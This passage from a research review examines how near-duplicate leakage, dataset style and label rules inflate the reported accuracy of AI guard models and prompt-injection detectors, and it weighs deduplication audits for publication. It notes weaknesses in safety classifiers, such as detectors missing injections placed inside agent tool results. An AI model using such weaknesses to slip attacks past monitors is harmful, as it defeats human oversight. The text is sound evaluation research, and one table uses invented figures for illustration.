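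Leakage is one possible reason the classifier did better on Aegis-2.0, and training on Aegis labels is another. The boundary between harmful and harmless differs across datasets, and a model trained on Aegis labels will tend to agree with them even on new prompts. Separating the two effects would require new prompts labelled under the same rules.

Oblakov and colleagues rescored their own model after removing overlapping items, but they flagged the Nvidia model's score without adjusting it. Their comparison marks overlap for only these two models. The other thirteen may also have trained on public texts that appear in the tests, so an unmarked score isn't necessarily free of overlap. A developer that audits its own model and reports any overlap can look worse than one that never checked.

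The HiveTraceGuard-Pro weights are public, so other researchers can run the model on new prompts. But they cannot repeat the overlap search with a different similarity measure or compare the labels of the matched texts, because the training corpus, the team's own test sets and the evaluation code are not public.

### Filtering and retraining

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained their model, a step missing from the HiveTraceGuard-Pro audit. StepGuard has four billion parameters and checks each action an AI agent proposes before the agent carries it out. For each unsafe sequence of actions in the synthetic training data, the researchers generated two safe alternatives that start the same way and diverge at the risky step. A random split would put many of these shared beginnings in both the training and test data, but the researchers avoided this by testing on separate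 benchmarks.

In one audit, researchers used an embedding model to find the most similar training example for each test example. When they compared only the user's instructions, at least 99.7% of the examples in each of five benchmarks had no training match with a cosine similarity of 0.90 or more. They concluded that near-duplicate instructions are unlikely to explain the classifier's performance.

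A similarity threshold of 0.90 may be too high to catch most near-duplicates. In Yang's audit, which used a different embedding model, the same threshold would have missed most of the duplicates. At 0.80, between 2% and 25% of StepGuard's test instructions had a match, depending on the benchmark and the training stage. Someone would have to read the matched pairs to find out how many are copies and how many only share a topic.

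Another of their comparisons is more informative because it needs no threshold and uses the same embedding model for both figures, which puts them on the same scale. The average similarity between a test instruction and its closest training instruction was 0.64 to 0.74. Within the training data, the average similarity between an instruction and its closest neighbour was 0.78 in one training stage and 0.83 in the other. On average, the test instructions were less similar to the training data than the training instructions were to each other.

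Descriptions of the agents' tools overlapped more. In one benchmark, R-Judge, up to 29% of the examples with tool descriptions had a match of at least 0.90. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed every training example with a tool whose description scored above 0.90 against any benchmark tool. This reduced the data for the first training stage from 3,000 examples to 2,814. They then trained one model on each version and compared their F1 scores, in percent:

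| Benchmark | All 3,000 examples | 2,814 examples without similar tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Bench-Dojo | 86.8 | 91.0 | +4.2 |
| TS-Bench-Harm | 78.2 | 74.6 | −3.6 |
| ATBench | 69.9 | 68.3 | −1.6 |
| R-Judge | 88.5 | 90.6 | +2.1 |
| Average | 80.9 | 81.1 | +0.2 |

The average hardly changed, so similar tool descriptions probably did not inflate StepGuard's results much overall. Results on individual benchmarks are harder to interpret because Zheng and colleagues trained only one model on each version of the data. The 3.6-point fall on TS-Bench-Harm, for example, could be due to leakage or chance. Repeated tests of a finished model gave nearly identical scores, but that doesn't show how much two models trained on the same data would differ.

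The experiment also covers only part of the training, because the researchers did not filter and repeat the second stage, in which the final StepGuard model learned from another 4,000 examples. They also did not test the effect of removing similar instructions, since they had found so few above their threshold. The experiment is still close to the template experiment that should be run on guard models, given the results on rumours, because it removes every training example that contains a recognisable element of the test, whatever the rest of the example says. However, the researchers did not compare this with removing 186 examples at random.

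Training data can also resemble a benchmark without containing copies of its examples. Zheng and colleagues generated their training examples using the risk categories of ATBench, one of the five benchmarks they tested on. ATBench's instructions were, on average, the most similar to the training data. Deleting near-duplicates would not remove the advantage that comes from sharing risk categories with a benchmark.

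### A benchmark inside the training data

Preeti, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026) report the largest effects in *TAP*. They trained language models to choose whether to answer a request, wait for more information, ask for clarification or refuse. A refusal is similar to a guard model's verdict, and they measured recall as the share of harmful requests that a model refused.

An audit of their own work found that an earlier version had trained on 256 of the 400 requests in HarmBench and then reported recall on all 400. They corrected this by testing on the other 144. In a separate experiment, they removed HarmBench from the training data altogether and used about 500 requests from AdvBench instead. The table compares recall for two ways of connecting the refusal decision to the language model:

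| | Trained on 256 requests, tested on all 400 | Trained on 256 requests, tested on the other 144 | Trained without HarmBench, tested on all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision read from a dedicated position in the text | 100% | 100% | 3.1% |
| Decision read from a general summary of the text | 99.8% | 99.5% | 0.0% |

Testing only on the 144 requests that were absent from the training data made almost no difference, whereas leaving all of HarmBench out of training reduced recall to nearly zero. The 144 requests were new to the models, but they came from the same source as the 256 in the training data and covered the same seven categories of harm. The corrected test therefore measured how well the models recognised more HarmBench requests, which is much easier than recognising harmful requests in general.

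A less accurate classifier in the same study had trained on exact copies of 256 of the 400 test requests. It caught 83.5% of all 400 requests and 79.2% of the 144 new ones, which implies 85.9% of the copied ones. Training on the exact copies seems to have raised its overall recall by at most a few percentage points, unless the copied requests were harder than the others.

Leakage may not explain all of the drop to near zero. Harmful requests made up a tiny part of the original training data, and the models trained without HarmBench refused almost no harmless prompts either, so they may have become very reluctant to refuse. A lower threshold might have caught many of the missed requests, and AUC would show whether the models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

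A second experiment tested a model with eight billion parameters on XSTest, which includes 200 harmful prompts written to resemble harmless ones. When all 200 prompts were in the training data, recall was 100% in each of three training runs. When Preeti and colleagues removed XSTest from training, recall fell to 20.5%. WildGuard, a widely used guard model, caught 91.5% of the same prompts.

In the inflation formula, d is 1 because every harmful test prompt had a copy in the training data, so the inflation in recall is 100 − 20.5 = 79.5 points. But the retraining also removed XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, which left the model with no examples of this style of contrast. To isolate the effect of the copies, the researchers would have had to train on one half of XSTest and test on both halves.

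They later trained the model on a broader set of 2,851 harmful requests, including about 2,000 that a language model had produced by rewording HarmBench training requests. Recall on XSTest rose to 100%. The paper says XSTest was not in this training data, but it also reports that removing XSTest training prompts lowered recall from 100% to 89%. These statements are hard to reconcile, so 89% is the safer estimate of the model's recall on XSTest prompts it hasn't trained on.

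If that figure is right, including XSTest in the training data inflated recall by about 80 points when the model had few other harmful examples, but by only 11 when it had many. The amount of overlap with the test was the same in both cases.

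## Tests on unseen datasets and newly written prompts

Preeti and colleagues left HarmBench out of their training data and then tested on it. A leave-one-dataset-out test repeats this for each dataset in a collection.

Developers usually compare the score on an unseen dataset with a score from cross-validation, in which they combine all the datasets, split the examples at random into, for instance, five parts, and test on each part after training on the other four. Almost every test example then has others from its own dataset in the training data. The difference between the two scores indicates how much the classifier depends on having seen a dataset before. Near-duplicates can contribute to that difference, but so can anything else a dataset's examples have in common.

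### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran both tests on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password. Fomin merged one small dataset into another with the same task, which left 17 to hold out one at a time.

The classifiers are much simpler than a guard model. Each one reads the activations of a general-purpose language model (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) and combines them in a weighted sum to produce a score. The table gives the AUC for classifiers built on four language models:

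| Language model | Cross-validation | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports that AUC is 8.0 to 16.5 points lower on unseen datasets than under cross-validation, although the AUCs printed for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier scores a harmless prompt as more harmful than a harmful one in 0.4% of pairs under cross-validation and in 8.8% on unseen datasets. Ordinary held-out testing did not reveal this drop, since the AUC was 0.997 on the official test sets of six of the datasets.

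Accuracy on those six datasets shows how uneven the gap is:

| Dataset | Official test set, dataset in training | Dataset left out of training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 points |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 points |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and injections) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 points |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 points |
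| Deepset (injections) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 points |
| SafeGuard (injections) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 points |

For each dataset, the two accuracy columns use different prompts, so small gaps between them mean little. Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, so a 2.5-point gap there is about three prompts.

Part of the lost accuracy also comes from the threshold. Fomin used 0.5 throughout, but the best threshold varied from 0.01 to 0.73 across unseen datasets. A classifier can rank prompts fairly well and still misclassify many of them if its scores are low on an unfamiliar dataset. The overall AUC has a similar weakness because it pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, which may score prompts on different scales.

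Results on a given dataset also depended heavily on the language model. The classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections aimed at AI agents, without having trained on any of them. The one built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them.

### Why the gap does not measure near-duplicate leakage

Leaving a dataset out of training removes the near-duplicates of its test prompts, but also removes its topics, format, types of attack and labelling rules. The gap in accuracy between seen and unseen datasets combines the effects of all of these.

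Fomin searched for duplicates and found that 10.5% of the data were exact duplicates across datasets. All of these were harmless prompts, such as common instructions and email headers, that appear in more than one of the wholly harmless datasets.

However, the relevant copies here are those within a dataset, which Fomin did not count. Cross-validation can split them between training and test data, and leaving out the whole dataset prevents this. If two datasets share a prompt, leaving one of them out keeps the other copy in training, so the leave-one-dataset-out test does not remove this leakage, although Fomin writes that it does. Copies within a dataset are probably common, at least among the 10,000 or so prompts from the LLMail-Inject competition.

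Fomin expects deduplication to widen the gap, but did not test this. The prediction is plausible for copies shared by several datasets. Removing them would make unseen datasets harder, while the cross-validation score is so close to its maximum that it might barely change. Removing copies within a dataset should narrow the gap, because it would lower only the cross-validation score. Without a count of those copies, it is unclear which effect would be larger.

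A rough calculation suggests that near-duplicates alone could explain the gaps only if most test prompts in each dataset had one in the training data. Suppose the classifier gets every copied Qualifire prompt right and 77.8% of the others, its accuracy when trained without Qualifire. For it to reach 95.8% overall, about 81% of the test prompts would need a copy in the training data. The same calculation gives 82% for Jayavibhav, 95% for Enron and 98% for Mosscap. The required shares could be lower if the copied prompts are harder than the rest, or if copies of some prompts also improve accuracy on others, as Spiesberger and colleagues found within a reasoning benchmark.

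Such a high share is hard to believe for Enron's emails but plausible for Mosscap. Fomin placed the same 36-word system message before every Mosscap prompt, so two short, unrelated attempts to extract the password could pass a similarity threshold because of the message alone. The threshold then determines whether the resulting advantage counts as near-duplicate leakage or as familiarity with the dataset's format.

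A leave-one-dataset-out test can also be too easy, because a similar dataset may still be in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist mainly of direct harmful requests. When Fomin left out one at a time, the classifiers labelled 71.1% of these requests correctly. When Fomin left out both, accuracy fell to 44.6%.

Exact copies can't explain this drop, since the search found no malicious duplicates across datasets. Related requests in different words might explain some of it. But removing both datasets also left far fewer plain harmful requests of any kind in the training data, and a classifier can hardly learn to recognise a type of prompt from few examples. Leaving out a whole category made little difference for jailbreaks (70.8% against 69.8%) or for injections hidden in other material (62.3% against 61.6%).

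### Dataset style as a shortcut

A classifier can score well in cross-validation by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from, because six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. For example, it can label a prompt harmless because the prompt is laid out like an Enron email, regardless of what it asks for.

Fomin trained a classifier to test whether a model's activations reveal which dataset an example came from. It was right 89.1% of the time with the raw activations that the main classifiers use, and 96.6% of the time with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable parts. Guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

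This shows that the classifiers could rely on dataset style instead of harm, but not how much they do. The gap also persists on five datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts, where the source alone doesn't reveal the label. It averaged 12.5 points on these datasets. Seven standard methods for reducing a classifier's dependence on its source datasets changed accuracy on unseen datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Switching off 14 features that seemed specific to particular datasets lowered AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that these features cause the gap.

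*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of style more directly. Its classifiers also read a language model's activations, and they were at least 98% accurate when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. When trained on one harmful dataset and tested on others, they caught 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench.

They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. The classifiers recognised only 8% to 37% of these rewritten prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions to break the original sentence pattern, accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench rose to between 83% and 100%. Both versions had the same harmless content, so the classifiers were evidently responding to the sentence pattern.

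Near-duplicates may have contributed to this result too. If the original harmful request was in the training data, the harmless rewrite had a near-duplicate there with the opposite label, and rewording the prompt made the two less alike. To isolate the effect of style, the researchers would have to rewrite only requests that had no exact or close copies in the training data.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, came closer to separating the effect of copied text from that of format. Liu tested fifteen released detectors of prompt injections in the results AI agents get from tools, such as calendar entries and database records. PIGuard's published training data included 53 of the 62 attacks in InjecAgent, but only as short standalone prompts. Liu inserted all 62 attacks into tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those it hadn't, so training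 on the exact attack text did not help once the attacks appeared inside tool results.

The comparison is weak because it includes only nine unseen attacks, which may have been easier than the other 53. But PIGuard's other results also suggest that format matters. It had trained on 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, an injection benchmark. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 95.1% of the BIPIA attacks and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. Copied text could also have raised the BIPIA score, since Liu found BIPIA material in the training data. Horizon-Labs' detector, which did best on both agent benchmarks, had trained on inputs formatted like an agent's data, and Liu found no benchmark text in the training sources searched.

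### Newly written prompts

Researchers can avoid existing datasets by writing new test prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. Young suggests that the models may have trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results cannot prove it.

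About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones. A model that labeled every prompt harmless would therefore be 38% accurate on the public prompts and 7% accurate on the new ones. This 31-point drop would occur even without leakage.

Recall gives a fairer comparison because it leaves out the harmless prompts. Young does not report it separately for the two sets, but the published totals narrow it to a small range for each model:

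| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard-8B's drop is real and very large. LlamaGuard-3-8B's reported loss of 26 points nearly disappears, because the model misses almost four in five harmful prompts in either set. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's small loss is not good evidence of robustness, because the model catches about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and wrongly flags about a quarter of the harmless ones.

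The remaining drops could come from leakage, but Young did not search any model's training data for the test prompts. Young also wrote the new prompts to be hard, with harmful intent less explicit than in most public benchmarks, so a classifier that had never seen either set would probably do worse on the new prompts. Disagreement over labels may also contribute, since a request with a plausible legitimate purpose could be unsafe under one developer's policy and acceptable under another's.

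Averaged over all the models, classifiers missed between 8% and 24% of the harmful public prompts in JailbreakBench, depending on the category, and about 45% of those in two collections of jailbreaks. Anyone assembling training data could have included any of these prompts, so being public does not by itself make a prompt easy to classify.

A detector can also score poorly on a new dataset because it was trained for a different task, and this can be mistaken for an effect of contamination. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a widely used detector, had an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on JailbreakBench's prompts, and treats this as evidence of memorisation. But ProtectAI trained the detector to find prompt injections, and JailbreakBench's prompts are mostly plain requests. Fomin found that the same detector caught none of the harmful requests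 in AdvBench and HarmBench, but caught 74% of jailbreaks and every attempt at password extraction. It would probably have failed on JailbreakBench even without leakage in the other test.

Removing copies also does not make two test sets equally difficult. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, removed matching texts between their training data and three unseen test sets. RoBERTa, a small language model, had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts) of 0.954 on familiar datasets, which fell to 0.748 on a mixture of HarmBench and ordinary instructions. A classifier based on word counts rose from 0.595 on familiar datasets to 0.808 on an unseen set of injections. Both classifiers had only 694 training prompts, but the rise shows that an unseen dataset can be easier than familiar ones.

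### Grouping related prompts before testing for change

Shire and Kim (2026) took steps to keep near-duplicates out of the test data in *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, before examining other kinds of change. The main part has 35,000 prompts, many of them paraphrases or versions with altered spelling. Shire and Kim grouped these prompts by source text, then split the groups to give 27,093 prompts for training, 3,989 for choosing thresholds and 3,918 for testing.

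They trained three classifiers, one based on word counts and two on the small language models DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They then tested each classifier on the ordinary test set and on several harder ones. For the two language models, the table gives averages over five training runs:

| Measure and test set | Word counts | DistilBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, ordinary test set | 0.966 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
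| F1, four specialised subjects | 0.951 | 0.889 | 0.960 |
| False positive rate, ordinary test set | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| False positive rate, security-related prompts | 41% | 47% | 38% |
| False positive rate, reformatted prompts | 79% | 78% | 81% |

The specialised subjects are medicine, law, finance and programming. Shire and Kim removed any prompt in this set whose character sequences had a cosine similarity of 0.90 or more with those of a training prompt. DistilBERT's average conceals a severe failure in programming, where it caught 43.5% of the injections, compared with more than 99% in the other three subjects.

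The largest changes were in false positives. The security-related set consists of 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as system instructions or security. The reformatted set contains some of these prompts, converted to a data format, surrounded by other text or given an official-looking opening. Those prompts were already difficult before reformatting, so the 78–81% does not measure the effect of formatting alone.

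The group split should have kept most near-duplicates out of the ordinary test set, so leakage is unlikely to explain why false positives are so much rarer there. But Shire and Kim did not compare the group split with a random split of the same data, so their results do not show how much the grouping lowered the score.

A group split also leaves in place a writing style shared by the training and test data. GPT-4o-mini rewrote every harmless prompt in the main dataset, while about half of the injections came from public injection datasets. A classifier might therefore recognise harmless text partly by GPT-4o-mini's style. GPT-4o-mini also paraphrased injections for two attack types that had few real examples. DeBERTa's F1 was 0.997 on the template-generated part of the test set and 0.983 on the rest.

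Additional training data can greatly improve results on one set of test prompts but barely change them on a similar set. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless security-related prompts to the training data, after removing duplicates of test prompts. DeBERTa's false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on 600 test prompts written for the benchmark, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on 872 similar prompts taken from public conversations and instructions. Testing only on the benchmark's own prompts would have made the problem look solved, even without any copied text in the training data.

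### An experiment that could separate the causes

To measure near-duplicates, dataset style and difficulty separately, developers would need to keep the test prompts fixed and change the training data in stages. Suppose they choose a set of test prompts from one dataset and write a set of new prompts for comparison. They would train the same classifier on three training sets of equal size, with the same proportions of harmful and harmless prompts. The accuracies in this table are invented:

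| Training data | Test prompts from the dataset | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All datasets, including near-duplicates of the test prompts | 97% | 60% |
| The near-duplicates replaced by other prompts from the same dataset | 95% | 60% |
| The whole dataset replaced by prompts from other datasets | 80% | 60% |

Near-duplicates account for 2 points of the 37-point drop from 97% to 60%. Another 15 come from everything else specific to the dataset, including its style, topics and labelling rules. The last 20 remain even when the training data contains nothing from the dataset, probably because the new prompts are harder, although they may also have less in common with the other datasets.

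Developers would have to remove near-duplicates of the test prompts, including reworded copies, from every dataset in the second and third training sets. They would also need to repeat the training with several similarity thresholds, and with different random seeds because a 2-point effect in a single run could be due to chance.

To separate the effects of style and topic, developers need pairs of prompts. They could write each new request, harmful or harmless, once in the dataset's style and once in a different style. If accuracy changes with the style of the same requests, the classifier is relying on style. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a partial version of this test. In one released set of attacks, every prompt contained the same request with a different ending. The researchers built a new set that combines the same attack template with 850 different requests, and they also tested those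 requests without the endings.

*Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) evaluates a detector with a leave-one-dataset-out test, a search for near-duplicates across sources and a paraphrase test. Each check can reveal a weakness, but only retraining without the near-duplicates shows how many points they add to measured accuracy.

Retraining large guard models would be expensive, and outsiders could do it only if the developer released the training data. Fomin's classifiers are a good place to start because each takes minutes to train, the datasets are public and the code is available. Researchers could supply the missing count of copies within each dataset and retrain the classifiers without those copies at very little cost.

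## Should a deduplication audit come before publication?

Few developers of guard models remove near-duplicates of their test examples from the training data and retrain, so readers cannot tell how much these copies contributed to most published scores. Conferences and journals could require some form of audit before publication, ask only for disclosure, or encourage developers to spend the effort on new tests instead.

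### What conferences ask now

ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main conferences on language technology, asks authors in its checklist whether they reported the number of examples and the details of their training and test splits. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks in its checklist for the data splits and how the authors chose them. Neither asks whether the training and test data share duplicates, so an author could describe a random split exactly and answer "yes" to both questions without searching for them.

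NeurIPS (2026) is more direct about competitions, and asks reviewers to consider whether the organisers have addressed leakage, contaminated training data and memorisation. For papers that introduce a dataset or benchmark, it gives reviewers a list of mandatory checks, such as confirming that they can access the dataset and that its documentation covers biases and limits. The list does not include a search for overlap between training and test data.

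In 2024, Mu and colleagues proposed adding a question to the ACL checklist about whether authors had performed "dataset exploration, such as applying data pre-processing and deduplication". They suggested a similar question for ICWSM, a conference on social media, and thought the idea would suit other fields too. ACL Rolling Review's current checklist does not include it. The proposed wording is also loose, since authors who removed repeated posts from their training data could answer "yes" without comparing that data with the test set.

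In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) divide leakage into eight types, one of which is duplicates shared by training and test data. They propose "model info sheets", on which researchers argue in writing that their results are free of leakage. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş cite their work as a reason for grouping near-copies. Arp and colleagues (2022) list ten common pitfalls in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. One of them is data snooping, or training on information that a deployed system would not have, a category that includes near-duplicate leakage.

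All these proposals are for fields wider than misuse detection. None of the guard-model developers discussed so far calls for a formal requirement, and there may be no such proposal for misuse detection.

### A compulsory audit

The best argument for requiring an audit before publication is that outsiders can't do one when the training corpus is private. They can test a released guard model on new prompts, but only the developer can search the corpus for copies of test data.

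It is also hard to predict whether near-duplicates will affect measured accuracy. Removing them barely changed the scores of hate-speech classifiers, but including XSTest in the training data appears to have raised one model's recall on it by about 80 points. An operator may rely on a published recall figure when deciding which other safeguards to leave out, so an error of that size could be dangerous. Requiring audits would also stop developers who audit voluntarily from looking worse than competitors who never checked.

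It is hard to decide what should count as passing the audit. A limit on overlap, such as 5% of test examples, would reward developers for choosing the search method that finds the fewest duplicates. In Yang's audit, a modest change in the matching threshold multiplied the number of matches. Even if everyone measured overlap the same way, the percentage would be a poor guide, because many duplicates don't affect the score.

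A limit on overlap could also damage the data, because the easiest way to reduce overlap is to delete one member of each matching pair. In misuse detection, many of those pairs are a harmful request and a harmless one that differ by a few words. A limit on the inflation in measured accuracy would avoid both problems, but developers can measure that inflation only by retraining.

### Disclosure without a pass mark

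Under a disclosure rule, developers would publish their search method, the overlap it found and the effect on the score, whatever the result. ACL Rolling Review and NeurIPS already treat most of their checklist questions this way. Answering "no" with a good reason is not normally grounds for rejection, and both tell reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. Oblakov and colleagues could then report their overlap with Aegis-2.0 without risking rejection.

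However, authors often fill in checklists carelessly. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a major language-technology conference. In the main track, they judged 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" answer to be poor or in bad faith, meaning very brief or empty. In about 6% of all checklists, the answer to a general question contradicted the answers to its follow-up questions.

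These figures show that many authors put little effort into the form, but the form may still affect research. Jinnath and Zhao had no comparable papers written without a checklist, and a short explanation may sometimes be enough. They also cite an earlier analysis of 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. Better papers may simply earn more of those answers, but authors who know about the pattern have a reason to avoid answering "no".

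A question that requires numbers would be harder to answer carelessly than a yes-or-no question. Authors could be asked how many test examples have a near-duplicate in the training data, under which measure and threshold, and how the score changes when those examples are removed. Readers could then check whether the answers are plausible. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), completed checklists now appear alongside accepted papers, and misleading answers can lead to rejection without review.

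A conference can require a deduplication audit and accept any result, as long as authors report it. That seems better than setting a pass mark or keeping the present rules, provided authors may skip an expensive step, such as retraining, if they explain why.

### Tests on unseen sources and private data

Another response is that searching for copies is a poor use of effort. Near-duplicates are only one reason why a test can be too easy, and a new source of prompts reveals the combined effect of all of them. Mishra and colleagues come close to this view. They kept related prompts on the same side of their split, yet almost every classifier did nearly perfectly on the 600 held-out prompts from familiar sources. They concluded that such scores are no help in choosing between classifiers and based their comparisons on 2,248 reworded requests instead:

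| Classifier | AUC, familiar sources | AUC, reworded requests |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, which reads a language model's activations | at least 0.998 | 0.62 |
| Linear classifier on activations | at least 0.998 | 0.81 |
| Word counts | 0.96–0.98 | 0.75 |
| Llama Guard 3, a released guard model | 1.000 | 0.81 |

The figures for the two activation-based classifiers on reworded requests are medians across 15 language models. The researchers chose rewordings that make harmful requests look harmless and harmless ones look alarming, so part of the drop comes from the requests being much harder to classify. Even so, a developer who stopped testing after the group split would have had a clean audit and a score of almost 1 for a classifier that handles reworded requests badly.

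Goehausen and Sousa also want tests on new material. They say the most important addition to their evaluation of the detector Gate would be attack patterns created after a base model's training ended. Such tests would avoid contamination from the pretraining data, which a search of the labelled data can't detect.

But a developer needs to search for overlap to know that a source is unseen. Safety datasets reuse prompts from other safety datasets, so one with a new name may contain old prompts. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that Llama Guard 3's training data may include public benchmarks that they used to test it. Readers also can't tell from a low score on an unseen source whether the higher score on a public benchmark, which the developer will probably publish too, is inflated.

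Private test sets stay out of training data for longer, but outsiders can't inspect their labels or difficulty. NeurIPS's *DatasetsBenchmarks FAQ* permits authors to hold back a private set to avoid contamination, as long as the public part of the dataset is the paper's main contribution. A private set also loses its value if a developer tests many versions of a model on it and keeps the best one, even if none of its text entered the training data.

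An unseen source is therefore a necessary addition to an audit. It can't replace one while developers continue to publish scores on familiar benchmarks.

### Duplicates that occur in real traffic

Allamanis argues that some duplicates belong in the test set for a programming tool whose users will submit repeated code. The argument applies equally to a guard model that has to stop known attacks from circulating. In either case, deleting every duplicate would make the score too low.

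The argument for keeping repeats works only if the test contains them at roughly the rate that users will send them. A sample of traffic collected after the training data might meet this condition, but a benchmark with five researcher-written versions of every request does not. Mu and colleagues recommend releasing datasets both with and without near-duplicates, because either version may be useful. A developer who claims to predict performance on real traffic could similarly keep the repeats and publish separate scores for repeated and new requests.

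### How developers split their data in 2026

Several papers from 2026 already include part of an audit. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş group prompts with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8, then keep each group whole whenever they split the data or resample it to estimate a margin of error. They calculate some other margins, including the one for recall, as if every prompt were independent. They choose their gateway's operating point on held-out groups. They also collected 3,003 records that are not among their 25,000 prompts, but these come from the same public collections as some of those prompts, so they test new examples but not new sources.

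*Not Safe for All* rewrote 4,616 prompts in five English dialects, then put 90% of the originals in the training data and 10% in the test data, each with all its versions. This split needed no similarity threshold because the original of each version was already known. A search for shared word sequences might have missed many of these links, because dialect changes spelling and grammar throughout a prompt. But two similar originals can still end up on opposite sides of the split.

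Mishra and colleagues cover both cases by combining recorded links with a search for near-duplicates. Shire and Kim likewise group prompts by source text in their benchmark for prompt-injection detectors.

In their vendor test of Gate, Goehausen and Sousa base their main result, an F1 of 97.4% at a false positive rate of 1.0%, on a random split of 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks. They then repeat the evaluation with near-duplicates grouped at a Jaccard similarity of about 0.8 and call the difference in F1 a leakage premium, but they do not state its value. They acknowledge that their search misses heavy paraphrases, translations and encoded text. The premium would therefore be an incomplete measure of leakage, but publishing it would still give readers more information than the random split alone.

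Papers that share a threshold of 0.8 may still apply different rules. Goehausen and Sousa compare sequences of five characters, and a pair of texts can pass the threshold on characters but fail it on words.

### What an audit costs

Searching for near-duplicates takes little time. Goehausen and Sousa report that the time MinHash needs grows almost in proportion to the number of prompts. Comparing embeddings of 2,000 test prompts with those of 500,000 training prompts takes a billion comparisons, which a single graphics processor can finish in seconds once it has computed the embeddings. Reading 200 matched pairs at half a minute each takes less than two hours. Retraining takes much longer, because each version of the training data needs several training runs to distinguish a small effect from chance.

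An audit has to count matches but doesn't have to delete them, so developers can keep borderline pairs and report matches with opposite labels separately.

Undisclosed training data is a harder problem. NeurIPS accepts "the code is proprietary" as a reason for not releasing code, so requiring companies to publish their training data would be a drastic change. Publishing only the number of test examples with copies in the training data would reveal much less. But a company can count copies only in data it holds, and it often builds its guard model on a base model that someone else trained. Goehausen and Sousa consider it almost certain that well-known prompt-injection datasets are in the pretraining data of any modern detector built on a large public model.

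Comparisons between products need particular care for the same reason. Goehausen and Sousa treat competitors' self-reported scores as upper limits, because the competitors may have trained on the test data. Their own detector, Gate, has a related advantage, because their random split trains it on four-fifths of the pooled prompts and tests it on the rest. Gate has therefore usually trained on other prompts from the same benchmark, while a competitor may not have trained on any. Gate ranks first on eight benchmarks, and this advantage could have contributed to some of those results.

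#### Sharing harmful text

Outsiders could verify an audit more easily if they had the training data, but releasing a large collection of harmful requests could help people misuse AI systems. Publishing a hash of each standardised text would let others find exact copies, but not near-duplicates, without reading the collection.

MinHash signatures would identify near-duplicates, but they don't hide the text well. Text made only of letters and spaces has 27⁵, or about 14 million, possible five-character sequences. Anyone who knows the hash functions could hash them all and work out many of the sequences in a text. Embeddings can also reveal much of the original wording. A secret key would protect the signatures, but someone trustworthy would have to hold the key and run the comparison.

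A third party could run the audit by taking the training and test sets and returning only the number of matches and the identifiers of the matching test examples. It would need permission to store dangerous material and confidential data, and developers would have to trust it with both. NeurIPS already accepts restricted access to a dataset when ethical reasons require it, so reviewers have some experience with a similar arrangement.

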